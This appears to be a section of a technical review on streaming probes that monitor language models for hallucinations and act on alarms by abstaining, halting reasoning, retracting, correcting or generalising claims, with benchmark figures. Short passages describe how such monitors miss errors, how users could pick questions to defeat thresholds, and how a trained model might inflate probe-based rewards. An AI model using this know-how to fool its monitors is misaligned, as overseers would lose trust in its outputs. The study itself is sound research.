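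*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) limits the opposite mistake by capping the chance that a correct text sets off even one alarm. This avoids the 0.9^48 problem, since the designer sets the false alarm rate for the whole text. In tests on written solutions to mathematics problems, the monitors' false alarm rates generally stayed within the limit. But limiting false alarms doesn't ensure that a monitor catches errors. With the limit near 30%, a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model, while a monitor using the 7-billion-parameter model's own token probabilities caught about half.

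### What the guarantee leaves out

A conformal guarantee holds on average over questions. A system could give fully correct answers to 97.5% of questions about well-known subjects and only 60% of questions about obscure ones, and still reach 90% overall if a fifth of the questions were about obscure subjects. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people would get fully correct answers much less than 90% of the time.

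The simplest guarantees also average over the calibration sets a team might have drawn. Goren and colleagues use a standard result for how much the true failure rate varies between sets. With a 10% target, it is typically between 7% and 13% for sets of 99 independent examples, and between 9% and 11% for sets of 999. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that meets the target for all but a chosen small fraction of calibration sets, but it sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data.

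The guarantee also covers only the kinds of error that the procedure for labeling the calibration answers can find. Obeso and colleagues' labeling procedure missed a fifth of the errors in their audit. The guarantee's strictness depends on which claims count as failures. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts irrelevant and unverifiable claims as well as false ones, so its 90% target is stricter than one that counts only false claims.

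All of these methods assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. Random draws from one stream of questions, answered by the same model with the same prompt, satisfy this. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists common ways to break it: calibrating on a benchmark of hand-picked hard questions, updating the model afterwards, and facing users who choose their questions to defeat the threshold. For the email filter in *ConformalGuard* (2026), the false alarm rate can rise by at most ε if the distribution of legitimate messages shifts by ε (the largest change in the probability of any event). With a 5% target and a shift of 0.1, the false alarm rate could reach 15%.

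Experiments that calibrate on one topic or model and test on another give mixed results. Chen and colleagues calibrated on text written by GPT-4 and tested on text from smaller open models. Reliability sometimes fell below the target, especially in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data restored reliability but left many more answers empty. Goren and colleagues got better results when they calibrated on one set of long factual answers and tested on another. The results were worse than when they used the same set for both, but stayed broadly in line with the targets, perhaps because both sets covered similar kinds of facts. Cheung and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of problem, and illustrated this with thresholds of 0.995 for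 arithmetic expressions and 0.156 for word problems.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests such methods on streams of 30,000 questions that switch from one trivia dataset to another. These methods need steady feedback on whether answers were right, which a system that writes biographies for the public may not have.

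Interventions that change the model's input partway through an answer cause a harder problem. If the system inserts a correction, rolls back or adds a retrieved document, the model writes the rest of the answer from an input unlike those in the calibration data. The probe's scores can then shift even though the question is the same, and if they do, the guarantee no longer applies. Deleting claims from a finished answer and stopping at the first alarm both avoid this problem, because the model writes nothing afterwards.

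*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), which studies models that predict the effects of actions, distinguishes interventions that change only how often each input occurs from those that also change how outcomes depend on inputs. Giving more weight to calibration examples that have become more common can correct only for the first kind. This reweighting also requires that every new input could have occurred during calibration. If the calibration answers were generated without interventions, few or none will contain inserted retractions, so there is little or nothing to reweight.

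The more direct solution is to calibrate on answers generated with the intervention switched on, separately for each candidate threshold, since each one produces different text. Even then, Cheung and colleagues' proof doesn't automatically apply, because it assumes that raising the threshold can only add text to what the system keeps, so any error already there stays. With rollback, changing the threshold changes the resampled text, which may contain more errors or fewer. A team can still measure the error rate at each threshold on fresh questions and choose the best one, but it then has to test that choice on a further set of answers.

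## Halting generation: abstaining from an answer and cutting reasoning short

Stopping is the simplest action a system can take when a probe fires. On a factual question, the system replaces a doubtful answer with "I don't know". When a model reasons at length before answering, stopping can also save computation if the model has already found the answer or the attempt is failing.

### The SimpleQA experiment

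Obeso and colleagues tested halting on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. They used the probe with adapters and the strong penalty against changing the model's text. Their system stops generating and abstains as soon as any token's score exceeds the threshold.

With the threshold at 1, the probe never fires. Llama-3.3-70B then attempts about 80% of the questions and gets fewer than 30% of those right. As the threshold falls, the attempt rate drops and conditional accuracy rises. The table shows five models with no monitoring and with a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

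| Model | Attempt rate | Conditional accuracy | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% | 86% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% | 87% |

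On 1,000 questions, monitoring reduces Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers from about 549 to 95, but also reduces its right answers from about 212 to 96. Obeso and colleagues conclude that a meaningful reduction in hallucinations currently means losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for users who expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the good of a right one. If the harm is less than about a quarter of the good, the unmonitored model is better. If the harm is greater than the good, never answering would be better than using the monitored model, because half of its answers are still wrong. Halting at a threshold of 0.5 is the best of these three options only between those limits. A lower threshold might extend the range by making the remaining answers more accurate.

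The probe did much better on TriviaQA, another set of short questions. There, the version with adapters caught 95% of Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers while flagging 10% of the right ones, with an AUC of 0.98. On SimpleQA it caught 83% but flagged 55% of the right ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72 if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. One possible reason is that the model firmly recalls few answers to SimpleQA's harder questions, so its right answers resemble its guesses. The trigger also differs, since the TriviaQA test scored only the answer's tokens, whereas any token in a SimpleQA response can halt generation.

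The halting experiment does not compare its results with those of a token-probability trigger, which could be a strong competitor on short answers. On TriviaQA, entropy detected Llama-3.1-8B's errors with an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.918 for the linear probe and 0.965 for the probe with adapters. For the 70B model, both probes scored well above entropy's 0.842.

### What a probe adds to a model that already abstains

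Models also abstain without a probe because their developers train them to. A probe has to improve on this baseline, which varies widely between models. Without monitoring, Llama-3.1-8B declined about 90% of the SimpleQA questions, while Qwen-2.5-7B declined about 20%. Despite declining so often, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on four-fifths of the questions it attempted, and the probe more than doubled its conditional accuracy.

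Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark measures trained abstention in current models. It asks factual questions in many fields and penalises wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy, 57%, so out of 100 questions it would get 57 right and 37 wrong, and decline 6. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

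A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful. The lowest on the benchmark, 1%, is from the very small MiniCPM5-1B, which probably can answer few of the questions and declines almost all the rest. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes accuracy, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 67%, and a combined score, where GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

A halting probe adds less to a model that already abstains well. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, one model guesses on 36 and the other on only 4. A probe as good as the one on TriviaQA would block 6 right answers from each model, but it would prevent about 34 errors by the first and fewer than 4 by the second. The second model needs a higher threshold for halting, since errors are rarer in its answers.

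The remaining errors may also be harder to detect. Abstention training presumably removes many guesses that are not based on a stored association, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be the confident false associations that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect.

A model's internal activity can contain information that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model generated its first word, they compared its score for the most likely token that begins an abstention with its score for the most likely token that begins an answer. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model went on to abstain or answer in 97.6% of cases. They then located a small set of components, typically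 about 5% of the total, that drive this choice, and trained a small classifier on those components' activity.

The classifier made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own preference. Some of this gain may come from tuning the classifier's threshold on held-out questions, but its AUC was also 0.08 higher. The model's own preference would have led it to decline 32% of answerable questions, and the classifier cut this to 12.7%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, these figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered anyway fell much less, from about 30% to 25%.

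Most of the improvement therefore came from answering questions that the model would have wrongly declined. A probe that can only halt an answer can't do this. To get the same benefit, a system must read the score before the model answers and let it override the model's decision to answer or to decline. Nguyen and colleagues also studied only questions that lack an answer or the necessary context, not wrong answers to answerable questions like those in SimpleQA.

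Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested the effect of adding a check to models instructed to abstain. The check compares three sampled answers, rephrases the question to see whether the answer changes, and measures how much of the answer appears in the supplied text. On 50 questions, GPT-4o with instructions alone answered or abstained correctly 98% of the time, and adding the check made no difference. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo improved from 94% to 96% with the check. On another 100 questions with no supporting text, where only abstention counted as correct, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 with instructions alone and on all 100 with the check.

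These models are old, the main test is small, and the check doesn't read hidden states. Still, the weaker model gained more, which fits the arithmetic above. The check also showed the expected weakness when two source texts contradicted each other. GPT-4o chose one text and repeated it consistently, and the check on its own let 70% of these answers through.

### Why refusing the whole answer fails in long texts

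A SimpleQA answer contains one claim, so abstaining loses at most one true claim and avoids at most one false one. Abstaining is much worse for a biography with 48 true claims and 12 false ones, because it loses all 48 true claims to avoid the 12 false ones. The risk of a false alarm also grows with length, as the previous section showed, so a system that halts on any high score would refuse almost every long answer.

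Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, measured this downside on five benchmarks of long factual answers. Their baseline was a model trained to abstain, not a probe. They graded answers with VeriScore, which checks each claim against web search results. The score combines factual precision with the ratio of supported claims to the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 1. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

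The table gives averages over the five benchmarks. The last column shows results for the method Luo and colleagues propose instead, including a second training stage where they applied one.

| Model | Original | Trained to abstain | Trained to answer selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 7.9 | 65.1 |
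| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

Abstention lowered the score of every model. For Qwen3-8B, the measure of how much the answers contain fell from 79.4 to 32.1. Factual precision also fell, from 60.2 to 32.5, even though abstention is meant to avoid errors. This is probably because a refusal counts as zero precision, so the drop doesn't show that the remaining answers became less accurate. Leaving refusals out of the precision average would give abstention a higher precision score, but the loss of content would remain.

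A reasoning model normally carries whatever it considered into its answer, whether or not it is reliable. As an alternative, Luo and colleagues let the model explore as freely as before but train it to use only the reliable parts of its reasoning in the final answer. To build the training data, they split the model's reasoning into steps, checked each step's claims against search results and labelled the step reliable if the results supported a large enough share of them. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer, omitting or softening anything that rested on unreliable steps. From these examples, the model learned to label the reliability of each reasoning step after writing it, and then to give a selective answer. In a second stage, the smaller models also learned from the word-by-word predictions of a larger one that had been through the first stage.

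The first stage raised Qwen3-8B's factual precision from 60.2 to 70.8 but lowered its content score from 79.4 to 73.1. The second stage brought the content score back up to 76.8, while precision fell slightly to 69.7. Labelling the steps helped little unless the answer also changed to reflect the labels. Qwen3-14B started at 67.5 and reached 73.1 with the full first stage, but only 68.0 when it learned the labels and kept its original answers.

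The loss of detail may be larger than these figures show. The final answers were 56% to 63% shorter for the three Qwen models. VeriScore gives no credit for supported claims beyond the expected number, so an answer that exceeds that number can lose some true details without scoring lower. Shorter answers save time, and generation was 21% to 37% faster.

### Ending or dropping one sentence

A system with a streaming probe can act on a single sentence rather than the whole answer. When the probe flags a name, the system deletes the current sentence from both the display buffer and the model's input, then either ends the answer there or lets the model continue.

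Ending the answer is reasonable if the model has already answered the main question, but in the middle of a biography it loses the rest of the text. Continuing keeps the later material, but the model may write the same sentence again because its input hasn't changed, so the system needs a limit on attempts. The system can also end the sentence early, but only if the doubtful detail comes last and the rest of the sentence makes sense without it. For example, if the model has written "She was born in Leeds in 1902" and the probe flags only the year, the system can put a full stop after "Leeds".

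Dropping whole sentences removes more true claims than deleting individual claims. In the earlier example of 48 true claims and 12 false ones, with a probe that catches 70% of errors and flags 10% of true claims, deleting individual claims removes about 8 errors and 5 true claims. If each sentence contains three claims and the 12 errors fall in 12 different sentences, dropping every flagged sentence removes about 9 errors and 25 true claims. If the errors fill four sentences, it removes nearly all 12 errors and about 13 true claims. Sentence deletion therefore suits text in which errors cluster, such as a wholly invented anecdote, better than text with an occasional wrong date.

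The rewriting step in *Only Say What You Know* offers some evidence for removing doubtful passages. In a check of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised average factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. But Luo and colleagues had the whole answer and labels from web searches when rewriting. A streaming probe would have to choose what to drop using less reliable scores and without seeing what comes next.

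### Stopping when the model has found the answer

Models that reason before answering often reach a correct solution and then keep checking it or try another approach. This uses extra computation and can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *ROM* (Real-time Overthinking Mitigation), Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a streaming detector to recognise when further reasoning has become redundant.

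The training data came from solutions to problems in MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. GPT-4o divided each solution into attempts and checked each attempt's answer. Every token up to the end of the first correct attempt was labeled 0, and every later token was labeled 1. A human who audited 100 solutions chose exactly the same boundary in 90 of them.

The first attempt was correct in 273 of the 284 training solutions, so a detector could score well by firing whenever a second attempt began. Such a detector would cut off a model that was correcting a mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore added examples in which a wrong attempt precedes a correct one, using a language model to write plausible wrong attempts where necessary. After training on these examples, the detector stopped too early in 2 of 15 natural solutions with a genuine correction, down from 10. It still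 stopped too early in about 11% of 130 solutions without a correction.

The finished system works as follows:

1. At each token, the detector reads the hidden states so far from one late layer, combines them with a running memory and produces a score.
2. When the score first passes 0.5, the system goes back to the nearest sentence or line break and discards the text after it.
3. It adds a fixed phrase that asks for the final answer.
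4. The model writes a short conclusion.

The detector has about 20 million parameters, far more than a linear probe, but adds less than 0.5% to the time per token. When Wang and colleagues replaced its memory with a linear classifier, the detector rarely fired and saved only about 10% of the tokens on MATH500, compared with 47% for the full version. A trigger based on a moving average of token confidence stopped too early, cutting reasoning by more than three-quarters but lowering accuracy from 90.3% to 70.0%.

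Across five models and five benchmarks, ROM shortened responses by 28% to 77%, averaging 45%. Accuracy stayed the same or rose in 22 of the 25 combinations. On the two models for which Wang and colleagues measured total response time, it fell by 20% to 70%.

Other methods need an explicit answer before they can stop the reasoning. At fixed token intervals, Dynasor (2025) extracts the answer the model would give at that point, and it stops once the answer has stayed the same for long enough. It uses no probe, and a stable answer can still be wrong. Another method, which Wang and colleagues call RP, uses a predictor trained on hidden states to estimate the chance that a candidate answer is correct, and stops if that chance is high enough.

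The table compares all three on a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens. AIME25 is a difficult mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 83.3%, 3,367 | 29.7%, 6,145 | 55.6%, 3,551 |
| Dynasor | 84.0%, 3,003 | 28.7%, 5,882 | 59.6%, 2,660 |
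| RP | 80.7%, 2,440 | 28.7%, 5,838 | 57.1%, 3,199 |
| ROM | 83.7%, 1,820 | 29.0%, 4,015 | 60.9%, 1,590 |

ROM saves the most tokens on all three benchmarks. The accuracy figures can't show which method is most accurate, because their margins of error are about 6 points on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond and 12 to 14 on AIME25. Wang and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves, though they used official code and settings where they could. Dynasor did better on Gemma-4-12B, where it saved 39% of the tokens on average and raised accuracy by 4.6 points. But it often stops generation too late. On MATH500 with Qwen3-8B, its stopping rule fired on 83% of responses, but it fired before the model had nearly finished on only 26%. ROM stopped 83% of responses early.

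All runs had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so a method could gain accuracy by forcing an answer before the model reached it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the same final-answer phrase to the full reasoning. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.5 to +1.4 points, too little to explain ROM's gains. Cutting the reasoning at random places but keeping as much of it as ROM did lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 points. The savings therefore depend on finding the right place to stop, though results with a much larger token limit could differ.

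### Stopping an attempt that is failing

Wang and colleagues trained ROM only on solutions that eventually succeeded, and did not design it to detect failure. In seven of eight tests, it fired less often on problems that the model never solved. That is sensible for a detector of finished solutions, but it lets the model waste long stretches of reasoning on those problems.

A probe used to stop failing attempts would need to predict a wrong final answer early. Chrabąszcz and colleagues made such predictions from how the probe score moves over time, and found that they come close to their best after about 5% of the reasoning. However, they are much less accurate than the group's predictions of harmful answers. Their basic probe reached AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Moving the classifier of score movements from MATH to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, lowered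 its AUC by 0.19. They tested only prediction, so the benefit of acting on it has to be estimated.

Suppose a model solves half of 100 problems, and a probe with an AUC of 0.75 flags 10% of the attempts that would succeed. On the bell-curve assumption, the probe also flags about 37% of those that would fail. If the model abstains on every flagged problem, its right answers fall from 50 to 45 and its wrong answers from 50 to about 31, so its accuracy on the problems it answers rises from 50% to 59%.

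Restarting does less harm when there is a false alarm, because it wastes only the tokens written so far. If each new attempt has a 50% chance of success regardless of the problem, restarting the flagged attempts once raises the number of right answers from 50 to about 57 out of 100. Restarting after 5% of the reasoning would add only about 1% to the total number of tokens. If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, restarting uses extra tokens without changing the number of right answers.

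The second case is a real concern because the signal appears so early. After 5% of the reasoning, many attempts can't have made their decisive mistake yet, so the score may mostly reflect how hard the problem is for the model. If so, a system would do better to abstain or pass the problem to a stronger model than to try again. A developer can check this by restarting a sample of flagged attempts and counting how many succeed.

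### Why these labels differ from hallucination labels

ROM labels tokens by whether they come before or after the first correct solution, while hallucination labels mark false text, so the two can disagree. If the model writes "7 × 8 = 54" in a failed first attempt, ROM labels those tokens 0, because reasoning is still useful at that stage. If the model repeats "7 × 8 = 56" after solving the problem, ROM labels those tokens 1, although the statement is true. A high ROM score is therefore a reason to answer, whereas a high hallucination score is a reason to withhold an answer.

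The other early-stopping labels also apply to more than the current words. RP's predictor evaluates a candidate answer, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probe predicts the final answer. The model can correct a false step later in an attempt, so neither label identifies which statement is wrong. These labels take much less work to produce, though, because mathematics problems come with known answers. Labeling invented names and dates requires a separate search for each one.

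The signals used for abstaining and for cutting reasoning short overlap. Wang and colleagues tested whether a simple probe was only recognising the phrases that end a solution. Its average score was 0.80 just after correct solutions and 0.36 just after incorrect ones, even though both often end in similar words. Obeso and colleagues applied their hallucination probes to answers on MATH, taking the highest token score in each answer. For Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.689 for entropy, although its training labels covered only factual entities. Such a probe could help a system decide whether to trust a finished solution, but the experiment didn't test whether it can tell when to stop reasoning.

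## Hedging, retracting or generalising the flagged claim

Stopping an answer or dropping a sentence removes true claims along with the false one. A system can avoid much of that loss if it lets the model keep writing and changes only the doubtful claim. In one biography from Goren and colleagues, an open model states that the film director George Cukor was born on August 4, 1899, but he was born on July 7. A system could deal with the date in four ways while keeping the rest of the biography.

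| Action | Possible result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "He was born, I think, on August 4, 1899." | Only a high probe score |
| Retract | "... on August 4, 1899. Actually, I'm not sure of that date." | Knowing which detail is doubtful |
| Correct | "... on August 4, 1899. Actually, it was July 7." | Knowing the right date |
| Generalise | "He was born in the 1890s." | A vaguer claim that is true |

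Hedging and generalising reword the claim, so they work best while the text is buffered and the user hasn't seen it. A retraction or correction can come after the user has read the claim, but the false statement then stays on the page.

All four actions change the text, since the steering tested in *Detection Without Correction* corrected no errors.

### Asking the model to review its own claim

Prasad and colleagues tested retraction and correction on Gemma-3-12B, using about 1,000 requests for long answers on people, medicine, law and academic literature. Step by step, the loop described earlier works like this:

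1. One probe finds each claim by deciding whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. A second reads the claim's hidden states at two layers, and a score of 0.7 or more sets off an alarm.
2. The system takes the earliest flagged claim and opens a separate context. The prompt there explains that a student wrote the answer and a grader flagged the claim. It tells the model to maintain the claim if certain of it, correct it if it knows the specific truth, or retract it if unsure, and to write a short continuation.
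3. The model makes 32 attempts. The system adopts the most common action, and a further probe picks the attempt most likely to have succeeded. There is one such probe for corrections and another for retractions.
4. The system inserts the chosen correction or retraction directly after the flagged claim, and the model continues from there. The limit is 30 interventions per answer.

In one answer about cardiac arrest, the model illustrated severe blood loss with a crash at a particular motorway exit on a particular day. The inserted text began "actually, let me check that", a phrase suggested in the prompt, and instead gave internal bleeding and dehydration as the usual causes. The grader counted this as a successful correction. Several other successful corrections also replaced an invented detail with a general statement, so correcting and generalising overlap in practice.

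Gemma handled this task badly before training. Given 1.14 million false claims, it tried to correct 48%, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the corrections the team graded succeeded, and most of the rest failed because they missed the actual error. Retractions succeeded 69% of the time.

Prasad's team then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with rewards that came mainly from the two probes that grade corrections and retractions. These probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own hidden states. The team capped the reward at 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction, to stop the model from defaulting to retraction, the easier action. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas grading the same attempts with web searches would have cost at least $344,000.

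The model quickly learned to retract false claims. After 60 steps, it resolved 53% of the false claims that the probe caught, almost all by retraction. After 360 steps, it resolved 52%, but about a third of those successes were corrections. These figures are for single attempts that the system recorded but did not insert. A team satisfied with retractions might therefore need much less training.

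### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the trained model, using the best of 32 attempts, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model without interventions. The table gives averages per answer, calculated from their full results. The original model with monitoring made only one attempt per claim.

| | Original model | Original model with monitoring | Trained model with monitoring |
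|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 63.6 | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| False claims written | 17.5 | 13.0 | 9.6 |
| False claims caught | – | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Caught claims corrected or retracted | – | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| True claims wrongly changed | – | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Errors left | 17.5 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Reduction | – | 31% | 58% |

The last two rows treat a successfully retracted claim as resolved and a wrongly changed true claim as a new error.

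Of the 58 percentage points, 10 come from training, because the trained model writes fewer false claims even without monitoring. Another 35 come from the inserted text's effect on what the model writes next. The remaining 13 come from the repairs themselves, after subtracting the damage to true claims.

The effect on later text doesn't seem to require good repairs. The original model resolved only about a fifth of the false claims the probe caught, yet inserting its attempts accounted for about 26 of its 31 points. Prasad and colleagues suggest that corrections in its own answer make the model more cautious. They did not test whether a fixed warning at the same places would work as well, though it would take much less compute than 32 attempts and a round of training.

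The trained model's reduction is still about 57% with a single attempt, so choosing among 32 adds little. Choosing helps the original model more. When the probes chose among 256 attempts, the share of caught errors that the original model resolved rose from 17% to 34%, compared with only 22% when the model graded its own attempts in writing. The hidden states thus contained information about which repairs had worked that the written grades did not reflect.

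With the probes' recall of 56%, out of 100 false claims that the trained model writes under monitoring:

- 44 go unnoticed.
- About 12 receive a successful correction.
- About 20 receive a successful retraction.
- About 24 set off an alarm, but the model handles them badly.

For every 100 false claims, the system also wrongly changes about nine true ones, so the net gain from the repairs is about 23 claims. Better detection alone would not solve this, because the model mishandles more than 40% of the errors the probe catches.

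One reason is that the score doesn't show which part of a claim is wrong. In one answer, the model invented a businessman named Sigmund Eisner as a party to *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxing stock dividends. The probe rightly flagged the claim, but the inserted retraction cast doubt on whether the case existed.

The trained model also changed nearly all of the true claims that the probe wrongly flagged, whereas the original model kept 29% to 44% of them, probably because training rewarded only successful corrections and retractions. If each change to a true claim counts as one error and 58% of caught errors are resolved, the earlier formula gives a break-even risk of about 0.63 for the repair alone. The 0.7 threshold is therefore reasonable, though a lower one might be worthwhile because of its effect on later text.

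### Lost claims, interruptions and derailed answers

The number of claims per answer fell about 7%, from 63.6 to 59.1. False claims fell by more, so the number of other claims rose from about 46 to 50. Some of those other claims are probably in the inserted sentences, and the grader couldn't verify others, so the rise may not be a gain in information.

An answer contains about six insertions on average, which must make it less pleasant to read. Prasad and colleagues ran a blind comparison using answers without insertions, and the AI judge preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. This shows only that training did not noticeably harm the model's ordinary writing.

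Repeated interventions also derailed the answer in about 3% of cases. The team had not trained the model on text containing such interventions, so each one moved the input further from the training data. In the remaining failures, an early, mistaken intervention contradicts the premise of the user's question. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the model first corrected a detail about a raid. It later wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

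An earlier version sometimes looped because the probe fired again immediately after each insertion. Adding line breaks after the inserted text stopped this. Prasad and colleagues expect that a stronger model and training with insertions in place would prevent the remaining derailments, but they have not tested this. A simple safeguard would be to limit insertions to a few per answer, or forbid any that deny the existence of something the user named.

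### The grader and the audit

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, labelled the claims used to train the probes and graded the final results with the same prompts and tools. If it tends to reject true claims about obscure subjects, the probe will learn to flag them, and Gemini will count the resulting retractions as successes. The scoring also favoured the probe because, when an alarm matched no error on Gemini's list, Gemini checked the flagged claim again and accepted the alarm if it now found the claim unsupported.

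In reply, Prasad and colleagues point to their audit of more than 500 random examples, in which they repeated the web searches and checked the marked claims, labels and grades. They don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini, so readers can't use the audit to correct the 58% figure. The comparison between 31% and 58% is somewhat safer because the same grader judged both systems. But training could still have favoured the second system by teaching the model to score well on probes trained on Gemini's labels.

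### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

Generalising avoids interruptions because the reader never sees the doubtful detail. It also works when the model can't produce the right answer. Goren and colleagues' version, Selective Abstraction, works on a finished answer.

The model first splits its answer into individual claims and gives each a confidence score from 0 to 100. For every claim that scores below a chosen threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions. "March 3, 1920" might become "March 1920", then "1920", then "the 1920s". The model scores these too, and the system keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. Finally, the model turns the selected claims back into prose. In a manual check of 582 steps between versions, 96% produced a less specific claim that followed from the one before.

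Risk here is the share of claims for which a fact-checking system finds no support in Wikipedia, and coverage is the Wikidata-based measure described earlier. The Cukor biography shows how they move together:

| Confidence threshold | What the text states about Cukor's birth | Risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | August 4, 1899, in St. Paul, Minnesota | 70% | 100% |
| 75 | The 1890s, in St. Paul, Minnesota | 38% | 68% |
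| 98 | The 1890s | 17% | 18% |

At a threshold of 75, the system removes the wrong day but keeps the wrong city, because the model's confidence in it met the threshold. Cukor was actually born in New York. At 98, the biography is mostly reliable but contains very little information. For example, one sentence reads "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

Goren and colleagues compared generalising doubtful claims with deleting them on five models. Averaged over the range of coverage, generalising reduced risk relative to deletion by 21% on biographies and by 13% on questions about other subjects. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Selective Abstraction was only 7% to 8% better than letting the model reword each doubtful claim freely. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from allowing vaguer claims, and less from the ordered series of versions.

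The uncertainty signal here is the model's stated confidence, not a probe. On one model, stated confidence separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.74, against 0.69 for the best token-probability measure. The advantage over deletion was nearly the same with either signal, at 26% and 27%, so it would probably hold with a probe too, though Goren's team did not test one.

A streaming version would have to hold the flagged claim in a buffer, generate vaguer versions in a separate context and score each one. Scoring could be difficult because a probe trained on names and dates may score a phrase such as "the 1890s" unreliably. Goren and colleagues deal with a similar problem by showing the model its confidence in the original claim and telling it that a vaguer version should score at least as high.

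The method also increased the average time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 8.5 to 80 seconds on the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Applying it only to claims that a probe flags would presumably take much less time, because the system wouldn't need to split up and rate the whole answer.

To see whether the vaguer answers were still useful, Goren and colleagues had AI judges compare 100 pairs of answers without knowing which was which. The judges preferred the generalised answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human who rated 30 of the pairs agreed with the judges' majority verdict on 25. But for GPT-5.2, the judges preferred the original 12 times and the generalised answer 3 times. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the five models on biographies, so generalising often removed correct details without fixing a serious error. Generalising,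 like halting, helps less when the model makes fewer mistakes.

### How readers respond to hedges

A hedge or retraction helps only if it leads readers to doubt the claims that deserve it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with 210 people and a puzzle task. An AI system had chosen puzzle pieces based on another person's descriptions, and about 64% of its choices were wrong. Participants read the exchange and decided whether to accept each choice. Most groups could not see the board and had to rely on the system's messages.

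| Message that participants saw | Wrong choices accepted | Right choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 36% | 74% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's stated uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

In the third row, the researchers used the known answers to place the hedges, so none fell on a right choice. Participants rejected many more wrong choices and only slightly more right ones. The hedges in the fourth row came from a signal that was close to chance on these examples. With them, participants accepted 7 fewer of every 100 wrong choices than with the description alone, but also 19 fewer of every 100 right ones.

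Prasad's probe is closer to the third row, since it caught a similar share of the errors and wrongly flagged only about 2% of the other claims. Hedges triggered by such a probe could therefore be useful, but the puzzle is an easier setting for readers because they know which piece the system should have chosen. Someone reading a biography usually has nothing to compare it with.

In the second row, a precise description helped people notice errors even without a hedge, because they could compare it with the piece they expected. Generalising a claim makes it more likely to be true, but it gives an informed reader less to check.

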